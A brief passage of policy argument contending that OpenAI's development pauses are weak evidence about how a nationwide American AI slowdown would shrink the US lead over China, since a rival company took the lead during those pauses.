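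OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about how much a national slowdown would shrink the American lead over China. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic took the lead, so the American lead did not shrink and probably grew. A rule that slowed all American companies at once would leave no domestic rival to take over. It would also have to last far longer than OpenAI's pauses to provide the year or two that Amodei wants.
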